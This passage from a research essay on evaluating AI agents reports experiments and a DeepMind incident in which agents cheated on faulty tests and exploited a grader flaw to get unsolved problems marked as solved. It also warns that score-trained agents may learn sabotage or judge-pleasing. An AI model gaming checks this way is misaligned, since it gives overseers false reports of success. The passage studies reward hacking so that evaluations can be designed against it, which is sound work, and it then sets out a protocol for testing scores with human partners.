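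In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model and in both open models that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

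Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer rejected it. The reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when another teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

Telling agents how their code would be scored led more of them to cheat, even when they had seen no example of cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who were not told this and had an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated.

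Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but similar cheating arose unprompted at DeepMind. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter that quotes DeepMind's account, 100 agents were working together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and 27 minutes later the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. DeepMind writes that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

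In both cases, automated checks decided what counted as success, not Elo, Nash averaging or α-Rank, so the results are not evidence that ranking agents against one another makes them cheat. Vaid's agents all worked on code, and their weights stayed fixed throughout. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated more often on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would have a lasting effect.

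The results do matter for ratings in one respect, because a score table treats an agent's behaviour as fixed, apart from its reactions to its partner within a match. If agents can see one another's accepted work, their behaviour also depends on what others have done without being caught, and a rating from isolated matches may not carry over to a team. α-Rank does model agents that copy success, but it makes them unlikely to copy a strategy with a much lower payoff, whereas many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that had visibly failed.

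### How to test a score before relying on it

A score is a sound basis for choosing partners if agents with higher scores also do better with people. It is a sound basis for training only if this remains true after developers train agents to raise it. Testing both conditions requires people who had no part in the training, enough agents to compare, and a second round of tests after training.

*The Hanabi Challenge* proposed a protocol of this kind in 2019, with AI teammates in place of people. The evaluator keeps a pool of teammates that the agent has never played with and runs 1,000 trials. Before play, the agent may study ten games that its new teammates played among themselves. The evaluator also reports how well the teammates do with their own partners and with one another, which gives a baseline and shows how varied the pool is.

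The same design would work with people, as long as their games haven't been used to train or select the agents. Sarkar and colleagues' expert partner provided such a baseline. In a mixed-motive game, the evaluator should record what the person earned as well as what the agent did, and ask whether the person would choose the agent again.

The number of agents matters as much as the number of people. Suppose an evaluator ranks n agents by score and by results with people, and the two rankings are unrelated. Their rank correlation will then average 0 over many such tests, with a standard deviation of

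1/√(n − 1).

If two measures are unrelated, the correlation between them across five agents has a standard deviation of 0.5. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Overcooked tests with human results used five agents, so a correlation of 0.5 there could easily arise by chance. With 20 agents the standard deviation is 0.23, and a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The 20 agents should come from many different methods, because runs of one method tend to share the same strengths and habits. Each person could play with a few agents chosen at random.

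A high correlation between the score and results with people before training doesn't show that training on the score will improve those results. Among agents not trained on the score, high scorers may do well with people simply because they are more skilled. Agents trained on the score can learn to raise it in other ways, such as private conventions, sabotage or pleasing a particular judge. The evaluator should therefore train new agents to raise the score, then test them with new people to see whether the results with people improve too.

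Three studies have done parts of this test, but none checked whether a score still predicted results with people after training had raised it. Jaderberg and colleagues included people in a tournament meant to assess agents from different stages of training. Zhao and colleagues noticed the decline in their model because they kept checking it on an outside benchmark while its Elo rating rose, but that benchmark was automated. Cui and colleagues counted deliberately bad moves, which took little effort and revealed a problem that the scores had not shown. If a score predicts results with people before agents are trained on it but not afterwards, developers could still use it to compare finished agents, but they would have to keep it out of training.
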